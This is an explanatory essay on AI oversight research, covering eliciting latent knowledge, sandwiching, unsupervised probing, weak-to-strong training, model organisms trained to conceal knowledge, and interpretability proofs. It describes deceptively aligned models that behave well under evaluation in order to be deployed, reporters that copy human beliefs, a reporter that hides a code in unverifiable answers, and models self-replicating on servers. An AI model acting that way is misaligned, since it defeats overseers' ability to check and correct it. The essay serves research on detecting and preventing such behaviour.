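# How theoretical and empirical research on AI oversight drew closer after 2023

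## How research on overseeing AI split into theory and experiment

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work the supervisors cannot fully check themselves. The need for it comes from how developers train language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. A model first learns to predict text. Its developers then show its answers to people, collect ratings, and adjust the model to produce more of what people rate highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but when they cannot, it rewards answers that look good, whether or not they are.

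Research on overseeing AI split into two approaches around 2021. Theorists, mainly at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded that year, looked for training methods that would work however capable AI became and whatever it learned. Teams at AI companies tested methods on the models they had. After 2023, each group began to borrow from the other.

### Why the overseer's judgement runs out

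A model can outperform its overseers without causing this difficulty. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, but its training didn't depend on their opinion because the rules of Go determine who wins. No comparable rules determine whether medical advice is good. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, had been trained on far more text about illness than the typical person who answers health questions on an internet forum has read. By default it still wrote like that person, because it had learned to continue text in a familiar style. To get its best advice, and to check that it was the best, a developer would need a judge who knew more than the people doing the rating.

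Deceptive alignment would make matters worse. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want during training and testing because doing so serves some other goal, and it would behave differently once good behaviour stopped serving that goal. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives the example of an AI that aims to get people to deploy it as widely as possible. Such an AI would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation, so further training would reinforce the aim and might only make the AI more capable of pursuing it.

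Whether an overseer could catch such a model depends partly on what the overseer can examine. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods use its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes on a particular input). If an honest model and a deceptive one give the same answers on every test, black-box methods can't tell them apart by comparing those answers. White-box methods might, but only if researchers can interpret the weights and activations, and mostly they can't. Christiano points out that nobody can work out from the internal structure of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model of 2026, how often it solves a certain kind of random mathematics problem; they have to run it and count.

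In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem as a thought experiment that underlies much of the later research. An AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery that its owner does not know how to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. Another part searches for action sequences whose predicted video people would rate as good. Some of these sequences stop a thief. Others replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone, and people watching the video would rate these just as highly. Yet the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, because it could not have predicted the video without that information. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK)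 is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even where humans cannot check the report.

Christiano and colleagues thought an engineer's natural response, installing more cameras and having them monitor each other, was sensible, but they would not rely on it. Extra cameras might fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and if they did work, it would be by luck, because of the particular systems people happened to build. The owner would also have to keep adding sensors indefinitely to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

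### The worst-case standard

That refusal follows from the worst-case standard, under which researchers reject a method if there is any plausible story in which it fails. Christiano also counted it as a failure if a safe system needed far more computation than an unsafe one of equal ability, because developers would then be under pressure to build the unsafe one.

The story only has to be plausible, meaning consistent with itself, with physics and with what people know about machine learning. It does not have to be likely. Christiano once considered a story in which an AI modelled the world at the level of atoms and so never formed any of the concepts its overseers cared about. This story contradicted itself, because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself in full detail, which is impossible. He then replaced the atoms with a model of the world that was merely lower-level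 or stranger than the human one, and could find no contradiction in the new version, so the method he was testing still failed.

Christiano and colleagues organised this kind of reasoning as a game on paper between a builder, who proposes an algorithm, and a breaker, who describes a case where it fails. One round, on the simplest proposal for the vault, goes as follows.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Attach a question-answering component, the reporter, to the predictor. Train it on cases so simple that people are sure of the right answer, and hope that its honesty carries over to harder ones.
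2. The breaker proposes a test case. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms of diamonds and robbers.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case. It would find the diamond's coordinates and convert them into an answer such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. This one works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.
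5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is implausible, pressing for details and looking for contradictions.

The builder loses this round. Both reporters give the same correct answers on the simple cases, so they get the same training score. If the human labellers make any mistakes, the reporter that copies people scores higher, because it copies their mistakes too. After a theft that no human could detect, that reporter will say the diamond is safe. The builder now has to propose a new algorithm. If the builder had won, the breaker would have looked for another counterexample to the old algorithm.

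Christiano and colleagues counted only unambiguous failures, so that the breaker could not win on a quibble. In such a failure, the model understands the question, gives a plainly false answer, and has the information that makes the answer false. Answering "yes" to "Is the diamond in the room?" meets these conditions when the predictor itself has planned on a fake diamond. They hoped the game would end either with an algorithm that nobody could break on paper, which would then be ready for testing, or with a test case so hard that it cast doubt on whether a solution exists.

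The main practical argument for working this way is speed. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is usually easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, and because the algorithm is supposed to work everywhere, the researcher may try it on drastically simplified examples. The Alignment Research Center says its researchers can rule out most algorithms without implementing them. Another argument is that a method that had passed the worst-case test would not depend on a forecast of how fast AI would advance. Christiano and colleagues feared that a technique suited to AI of roughly human ability could break down soon after AI passed that level, with little warning and too little time to invent a replacement.

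Christiano brought the habit from theoretical computer science, where researchers routinely ask how an algorithm performs on the worst possible input. According to METR's *Paul Christiano* page, he did his doctorate in the theory group at Berkeley. He acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect. An algorithm's input is an exact object, such as a particular network of points and lines, and anyone can check what the algorithm does with it, but nobody can specify a story about the world completely, so the players have to judge whether it is plausible. Christiano replied that cryptography began informally too, with accounts of how an eavesdropper might learn a secret, and arrived at precise definitions later. That is a fair precedent for tolerating vagueness at the start, but it doesn't show that research on AI oversight will find precise definitions too.

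A more serious drawback, which the Alignment Research Center acknowledges, is that the approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". The round above shows how this could happen. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training data. Nothing in the game rules out that gradient descent nearly always finds the honest reporter on real networks. If it does, the simplest proposal would work in practice despite failing in the game.

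Christiano and colleagues partly answered this by arguing that real models, though messier than the simple predictors in their test cases, would probably reason in similar ways some of the time, and that it would be odd for a method to work on messy reasoning but fail on simple reasoning. This argument is persuasive for methods that have to read or translate a model's reasoning. It is less persuasive for methods that rely on some regular tendency of training, because the breaker can assume that the tendency is absent.

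How much this drawback matters depends a good deal on how likely it is that a worst-case solution exists. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in spring 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance of developing an algorithm that looked on paper as if it should just work. He added that most people around him were much more doubtful, though happy for him to try.

### Sandwiching and the empirical standard

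Under the opposite rule, empirical adequacy, researchers accept a method if it works well enough on the models and tests at hand. This rule is hard to apply to oversight because researchers can't tell whether a supervision method succeeded if nobody can check the model's work.

Ajeya Cotra, who later co-wrote the ELK report, suggested a way round this in early 2021, when she worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Researchers choose a task on which a model is sandwiched between two groups of people, more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts then try to supervise the model, with whatever assistance the method under test provides. The method works to the extent that their judgements, or the model they train, are as good as those the experts would have produced.

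In one version, software engineers first train a model to write short programs, and people who cannot code then try to reach the same level of performance by some other process. In another, supervisors who know only English or only French oversee translation between the two with the help of a dictionary. In a third, people supervise answers about a research paper after seeing only its abstract, and the researchers check how well they did by letting people read the whole paper. Supervisors might get help from a second model that explains technical terms, a procedure that divides a hard question among many people, or a debate between models.

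A company that only wanted a good product would hire the experts. Sandwiching experiments deliberately rule this out because the experts represent a kind of overseer that will not exist once models surpass everyone.

In 2020, a team that Christiano led at OpenAI had already used human ratings to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, and its summaries were better than the ones the posters had written. The raters could judge the summaries without help, so the experiment didn't test the hard part of the problem. But it did produce a small instance of the failure in the vault example. The training relied on a second model that predicted people's ratings, and when the team optimised too hard for high predicted ratings, the summaries became repetitive and sometimes offensive. The team kept this in check with a penalty for straying too far from the way people write. The penalty was enough for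 these summaries, which made the method empirically adequate, but a theorist would want to know what happens when it isn't enough.

One argument for experiments of this kind was that engineers would learn how to select and train human judges, how to combine their ratings, and which forms of assistance helped. Funders and colleagues could recognise progress more easily in an experimental result than in an argument on paper. More people could also do the work. Cotra thought a capable software engineer could retrain and begin contributing within six to twelve months, whereas conceptual research required a taste that was hard to define and even harder to teach. And if models were going to misbehave seriously, it was better to find out while they were still too weak to do catastrophic harm.

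Christiano wanted such teams inside the laboratories and had spent much of his time at OpenAI trying to establish one. He thought there was a reasonable chance that the problem would not be especially hard and that people would still fail because they did a poor job under pressure. He saw teams with experience aligning the best current models as the best protection against that. If the problem did need big new ideas, the same teams would have to test and adopt them.

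Sandwiching can only test oversight on tasks that some human can grade. Applying its results to systems that outperform every expert requires assuming that the methods that helped non-experts will still help when no expert can check the answers. Deceptive alignment makes this assumption even less secure, because a model waiting for a chance to defect would also perform well when experts were checking. Cotra acknowledged this weakness in her proposal. She expected milder forms of treachery to appear before the full-blown kind, and noted that hardly any other research addressed treachery directly. She may well be right about the early warnings, but the worst-case standard does not let researchers assume them, because nobody has shown that a scenario without them is implausible.

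### The position in 2023

Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he has since joined. He left at the end of January 2021, a few weeks after OpenAI announced the departure of Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, who went on to co-found Anthropic. Several other people left around the same time. Christiano said that the timing was not a complete coincidence, but that he left mainly because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and that OpenAI was not the best place for it. The applied team he had helped to start continued under Jan Leike. ARC began with Christiano as its only researcher.

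For a time ARC also housed an experimental group, ARC Evals, run by Beth Barnes. It tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for what it called autonomous replication, meaning whether a model could keep itself running on a rented server, obtain money, and use it to make more copies of itself. The testers gave a model tools for running code and browsing the web, set it a task such as installing another language model on a server, and examined its actions one at a time. If the model tried to send an email, the testers intercepted it and one of them wrote the reply. These black-box tests of what models could do had little to do with the builder–breaker game, and ARC Evals described itself as largely siloed from ARC's other work. In September 2023 it announced plans to leave, and on 4 December it became METR, a separate nonprofit. ARC lost a group of experimenters, but the move did little to separate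 theory from experiment because the two already had few ties.

By then each side had a fairly settled criticism of the other. Christiano thought that experimentally minded researchers were more optimistic than he was about how much people could verify, how alien the knowledge inside AI systems would be, and how well it would work to deal with problems as they arose. He granted that their intuitions were coherent but complained that nobody had written them up well. Empirical researchers objected that theorists were preparing for the most pessimistic assumptions about how models learn, and that a method that was impossible under those assumptions might still be achievable for the networks that training actually produces.

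Researchers disagreed about where to begin, but they did not split neatly into theorists and experimenters. Cotra proposed sandwiching and later that year helped write the ELK report. Christiano wanted to start with theory, but he expected spending on applied work to eventually exceed spending on theory by orders of magnitude, even if the theory succeeded. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was on the way, in which case only the empirical work would matter.

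## Eliciting latent knowledge as a laboratory task

Within a year of the ELK report, researchers were citing it in experiments on real language models. Each experiment kept some conditions of the original problem and dropped others, so any comparison has to start with an exact statement of that problem.

### The problem and its two reporters

Christiano and colleagues begin with a model that somebody would train anyway, with no thought of safety. It has an architecture, a training procedure and a loss, which is the number that training tries to make small. To solve ELK, a researcher has to supply a modified architecture and training procedure that yield a model meeting these conditions:

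- It costs about as much to train and run as the original.
- When nobody asks it anything, it does the original job about as well.
- When somebody asks it a question in ordinary language, it does not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does not formally define "knows". It sets conditions for an unambiguous failure in its builder–breaker game, and it also describes looking for a feature of the model's computation that tracks the fact in question and lowers the loss by doing so.

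In the vault story, the predictor forms an internal state $z$ and uses it to produce the video it expects. Write $o(z)$ for everything a person gets to see: the opening video, the planned actions and the predicted ending. A reporter takes a question $q$ and the state $z$ and returns an answer. Christiano and colleagues call the honest reporter the direct translator and the one that copies human judgement the human simulator. With $T$ for translation and $H$ for human inference:

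$$R_{\text{direct}}(q,z) = T(q,z) \qquad R_{\text{human}}(q,z) = H(q,o(z))$$

The people who train the reporter cannot read $z$, so the penalty for a bad answer depends only on $q$, $o(z)$ and the answer. The two reporters, $T$ and $H$, therefore do equally well in training, since they agree on every question that people can judge correctly and differ only where $o(z)$ leaves out the relevant fact.

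Two of the conditions have proved especially hard to reproduce in a laboratory. First, the overseer has no correct answers to the questions that matter. Second, the method has to work however training has shaped the model's internal workings, even if the model uses concepts alien to humans or tries to mislead its overseers.

### Why the worst case is still open

A builder can try to separate the two reporters with better training data. Suppose a trusted person runs the vault's machinery, deliberately tampers with the camera and then labels what happened. This person knows which of a hundred possible software flaws they exploited, but an onlooker would probably think of other flaws and miss that one, so a reporter that copies the onlooker gets answers wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that checks all hundred flaws. It reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts, and it fails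 only when a plan relies on physics that no human has learned.

AI assistants might teach people that physics, but doing so might take too much computation. Christiano and colleagues compare an imagined future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Training the second model could easily take far more computation, and a solution to ELK is allowed only a little extra. People could instead adopt whatever picture of the world predicts best, without working it out themselves. But that picture may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and then they can't use it to label anything except the video. The remaining task is to find how the model's concepts correspond to human ones, which Christiano and colleagues call ontology identification.

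Another approach is to leave the data unchanged and penalise some feature of the human simulator. A penalty on complexity would count against the simulator because it has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but it could count against the translator even more. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human, whereas the translator's grows with the distance between $z$ and human concepts, which the breaker can make as large as the counterexample requires. A penalty on computing time has a similar problem. So does a penalty on answers that are inconsistent across scenarios, because a bad reporter can learn to look consistent, although Christiano and colleagues call their argument on this point "very far from watertight".

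In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose ways to elicit latent knowledge. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had already listed, and ARC then looked for new ones.

Sam Marks, for instance, proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. In one hypothetical series of thefts, the thief raises a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that represents the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" greatly changes what a sentence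 describes while barely altering the predictor's state, so an honest reporter's answers would change abruptly too.

Several other winners, including Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that were useful to another AI. A dishonest reporter could earn that reward by hiding a code in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

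Nobody has found an algorithm that survives this game or shown that none exists. In the ELK report, Christiano put the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. He and his co-authors were no longer sure that the problem had a single fundamental difficulty rather than a series of technical ones.

### Searching for truth without labels

A statement and its negation can't both be true, and a researcher can use this fact without knowing which one is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues used it to build a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

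1. Turn each yes–no question into two texts, $x^+$, which answers "Yes", and $x^-$, which answers "No".
2. Run a language model on both and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the answer word no longer separates the two groups.
4. Train a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a probability $p$ that the text is true, to minimise this loss, averaged over all questions:

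$$L = \big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, so on its own it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything. The minimum term prevents this because it is small only if one of the probabilities is close to zero.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. The CCS loss does not determine whether a high probe output means "true" or "false", so Burns, Ye and colleagues scored the probe both ways and reported the better result.

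"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tested whether models could be made to say things they "knew" to be false, by starting the prompt with a list of wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS applied to its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A list of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the list of wrong answers may simply have confused UnifiedQA. This weakens the result as evidence that a model's knowledge can survive when its output is false.

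CCS kept the condition that the method learns without correct answers, but dropped the requirement that it work in the worst case. Burns, Ye and colleagues described ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and their own as an empirical one on which current models allowed progress. They also acknowledged that they had not tested CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no way to set up such a test. Ordinary people could answer many of the questions, such as whether a film review was positive, so the results provide little evidence about knowledge that people lack. This limitation is partly unavoidable, because researchers need an answer key to score any method.

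In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) responded much as a breaker would. Varma, one of the ELK prizewinners, was by then at Google DeepMind. They first proved that CCS's loss does not single out knowledge. For any rule $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, setting $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$ gives a loss of zero, the best possible, because the two probabilities add up to one and one of them is zero. The rule could be whether the question has an even number of letters, or whether a person would say "yes", so the human simulator also minimises the loss.

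The proof shows that bad probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore looked for bad probes in real models. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and ran CCS and two simpler methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, which is chance level. Many of the CCS probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

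In a more natural version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another, Alice gave no opinion on the final example, but in earlier examples she had answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies and performed well on everything else. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answer in this version.

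*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to step 3. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and CCS then implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues expected more sophisticated methods to have the same problem. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent as knowledge. They thought there would be many such features, whereas Collin Burns had earlier suggested there would be few enough for researchers to list them and pick out the model's own. Their experiments don't settle how many there are, because Farquhar and colleagues planted the rival features themselves. They also admitted that a probe that seemed to follow Alice might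 only have been checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. But the theorem refutes the original argument for CCS, that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency conditions.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

In December 2023 an OpenAI team that included Burns turned to the overseer's side of the problem. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human overseer with a small model. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison they also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the fraction of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

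$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, PGR is 0.5. A student that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. For the smallest supervisor paired with the largest student, the median was about 25%. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for trusting its own confident predictions raised it to nearly 80%. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. On the task closest to alignment work, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

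The experiment contains a version of the human simulator, because a student can reduce its training loss by predicting what its supervisor would say. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues cited the ELK report for this worry and found some evidence of it. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers. However, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did.

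The theorist's argument still holds in the limit. As Burns, Izmailov and colleagues noted, a student that fitted the weak labels with unlimited data should imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. The good results of plain training therefore depend on training being short and on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to learn. They warned that human mistakes may be much easier to learn. GPT-4's training did little to teach it how a small model goes wrong, whereas a future model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what people say. They added that GPT-4's training text probably included human answers to similar tasks, so its knowledge may have been easier to elicit than knowledge no human has.

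Mathematical work on this set-up followed. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that in one setting, and under certain assumptions, a strong model outperforms its weak teacher by at least the amount the two disagree. The proof explains the experiments but does not bring a worst-case solution any closer, because a breaker would start by denying the assumptions.

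Burns, Izmailov and colleagues defended working on the easier problem. They argued that earlier work had either addressed the core difficulty with theory and toy problems or studied people supervising current models, where the difficulty did not arise. Their set-up included part of the difficulty, worked with any task and any pair of models, and ran quickly because it involved no humans. They saw removing the remaining differences between their set-up and the real problem as part of the research, and said that strong benchmark results alone would not justify trusting superhuman models. The speed has also helped AI agents do this research, a use that Burns and colleagues may not have expected. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that agents working on weak-to-strong training by themselves had outperformed human researchers.

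The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already welcomed this kind of work in 2022. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* says that experiments might clarify the way to a fully general solution or produce something good enough for realistic networks. It suggests toy versions of the vault, such as a grid with a diamond on a pressure plate, two cameras that report only colour, and a robber who wakes up after 200 steps. ARC expected these to be easy instances of ELK, because there was little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator. The theorists' toy problems therefore also left out the hardest part of ELK, and the case for the laboratory work depends on someone adding it.

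### Eliciting knowledge without any supervisor

By 2025 researchers had an unsupervised method that worked far better than CCS. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a collaboration led from Anthropic, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which has a model label a dataset by itself and then trains it on those labels. ICM looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score:

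$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

To compute $P(D)$, the algorithm hides each label in turn, uses the model to estimate that label's probability given all the others, and adds up the log probabilities. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both marked correct. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I(D)$, the model could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

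Checking every possible labelling would take too long, so ICM starts by randomly labelling a few examples, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck.

These are the accuracies, in per cent, that Wen and colleagues report for Llama models:

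| Task | ICM | Trained on correct labels | Trained on crowdworkers' labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 63.0 |
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 67.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | – |

The blogging task comes closest to ELK because the people Wen and colleagues recruited got only about 60% right. The method elicited knowledge from the model that its would-be supervisors lacked, without their help. The correct answers were available only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

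Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, and then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the ICM-trained assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model judged both assistants, so the comparison measures how well they met Anthropic's existing standard and doesn't test whether they were right where that standard is wrong.

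ICM can only find concepts that already stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than chance at predicting which poems this person would like. They presented $P(D)$ as their answer to the DeepMind critique, since it requires a labelling to make sense to the model as a single concept. This excludes arbitrary rules like "Banana" and "Shed", but it doesn't obviously exclude "what a person would believe", a single concept that language models grasp well. The result on misconceptions is the best evidence against this worry, because the popular answer there is often wrong. But people have corrected many of these misconceptions in print, and Wen and colleagues could not check whether Llama's training data contained the test questions.

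*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to personas, including typical respondents from different countries. On a set of international survey questions, examples labelled by ICM led to 71.7% accuracy, against 71.2% with the true labels. Turkish and Jordanian personas gained a lot, Nigerian and Russian ones showed no significant gain, and the Brazilian persona got worse. The result is good for anyone who wants a model to represent many points of view, but awkward for ELK, because coherence led the model to the opinions of whichever character it was playing, as Farquhar and colleagues had predicted.

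In early 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including ICM co-author Fabien Roger, argued in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets made these methods look better than they were. In those datasets, nothing stands out more than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and the model can answer every question. The group built datasets that lacked these properties and tested both unsupervised methods and methods that train on easy questions in the hope of getting honest answers to hard ones. No method was reliable on any of the challenges, and combining methods only partly helped.

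Researchers found ways in which the test was too easy, removed them, and measured again, which is how the laboratories had said their programme would work. The methods became unreliable once the test came closer to the original problem, which also supported the theorists.

### Models that hide what they know

None of the models discussed so far had an incentive to conceal an answer. To study concealment, researchers began to build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw so that others can test methods for finding it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) presented an early example. In November 2025 Anthropic described a varied collection of dishonest model organisms, which its researchers used to compare methods for making models honest and for detecting their lies. These models provided the test that Burns, Ye and colleagues had lacked three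 years earlier.

A model trained to lie for an experiment may not lie the way other models do. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) therefore uses Qwen3, a family of Chinese models whose weights are public. These models have correct information about censored topics but were trained to conceal it. Three techniques drew out the most of this information: writing the opening words of the model's answer, showing it example questions and answers first, and training it further to be honest. The best techniques also worked on larger open-weight models.

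Asking a language model to classify the answers detected lies nearly as well as is achievable. Probes on the activations did about as well and used less compute. These results are encouraging for anyone who has to audit a censored model today, but they give little support to the idea that overseers will need to look inside a model, because a simple question was enough here.

These experiments again used an uncooperative model, but the overseer was no longer ignorant. People already knew the concealed facts, so the experimenters could tell when a technique had worked. Qwen3's concealment is also a habit confined to certain topics. A deceptively aligned model would have a reason to defeat the test, for example by learning to give a false answer even when someone else had written the first words of the answer.

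*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (September 2026), a paper on reading knowledge that a model won't reveal, cites older research on human lie detection that faces the same difficulty. In the concealed information test, an examiner watches for a bodily reaction to a detail that only a guilty person would recognise, so the examiner has to know the detail beforehand.

Two other Anthropic projects come close to building the hypothetical reporter in the ELK report. In December 2025, Anthropic researchers described activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. They tested the oracles in settings very unlike their training, such as uncovering misalignment that later training had introduced. In April 2026, they described introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. The adapters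 also worked on models fine-tuned in quite different ways.

If a reporter reveals a behaviour that nobody could see in the model's ordinary output, it is doing more than imitating an onlooker, which is evidence against the crudest human simulator. But researchers who plant a behaviour and then reward a model for reporting it are doing much the same as the trusted person who tampers with the vault's camera and labels the result. The breaker's objection to that proposal therefore applies here too, since the reporter may learn to recognise everything human researchers could have thought of planting and still miss behaviours that would not have occurred to them.

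## Compact proofs as a measure of understanding

When a model describes its own activations in words, its overseers have to trust or check the description. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers instead reverse-engineer a network's weights and activations to explain how it computes its output. These explanations also need checking, because an explanation can fit every example the researchers examined and still be incomplete or wrong.

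In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed that someone who understands a network should be able to prove it is accurate with far less computation than running it on every possible input. ARC funded the work, and Christiano gave it initial support. The project combined a theorist's demand for guarantees with experiments on trained, though very small, networks.

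### Length and tightness

Let $s$ be a network's true accuracy, averaged over all inputs. The theorem to prove is $s \ge b$ for some number $b$. The proof consists of a program that takes in the network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running the program on a particular network gives $b$.

Nearly all of the proof's length is the record of running the program, so Gross and colleagues defined length as the amount of computation needed to run it. They measured this both by how the running time grows with the size of the network and its input, and by the number of arithmetic operations. They defined tightness as the ratio $b/s$, which is 1 for a perfect bound.

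A proof about a network's accuracy can easily be compact or give a tight bound if it doesn't have to do both. Proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no computation, and a brute-force proof, which runs the network on every input, gives the exact accuracy. An account of the network's mechanism is useful if it leads to a proof with a better combination of compactness and tightness.

The account allows the program to treat many inputs as one case, or to replace part of the network with something simpler. The program must assume that whatever the account leaves out is as harmful as possible. Interpretability researchers commonly test an account by replacing the supposedly unimportant parts of a network with zeros or averages and seeing whether the network still works. Gross and colleagues instead used the worst possible replacement, a procedure they call pessimal ablation. The breaker in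 ARC's game on paper also assumes the worst, but may imagine any network that training could plausibly produce, while pessimal ablation covers only the unexplained parts of one finished network.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

In the Max-of-K task, a network reads K whole numbers and outputs the largest. The main experiments used K = 4 and numbers from 0 to 63, which makes about 16.8 million possible sequences. The network was a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with only one layer and one attention head. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from the positions in a sequence, with weights that depend on the content of those positions. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the possible sequences. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

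Gross and colleagues reverse-engineered one network and then checked that the others worked in the same way. They found three components:

- The first sets the attention weights. Each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it.
- The second copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights. It copies unreliably below about 7, but this matters for only around 0.01% of sequences.
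- The third is a direct path from the last number in the sequence to the output, and it contributes almost nothing.

The network therefore finds the largest number by giving it the most weight and copying it.

The brute-force proof uses none of this, but the next one, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, uses the division into components. Because the head takes a weighted average, the network's behaviour on a varied sequence lies between its behaviour on simpler ones. To cover the sequence 5, 20, 63, 10, for example, it is enough to check sequences that contain the largest number (63), the last number (10) and at most one of the others. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequence.

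Sub-cubic proofs also use the account of the weights. The head gives numbers well below the largest so little weight that the program can group them and assume the worst case for them. The program can also simplify the table of attention scores, which has a row for every possible last number and a column for every number the head might attend to. All the rows are nearly the same, so the table is close to rank one and a single list of 64 scores describes most of it.

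| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
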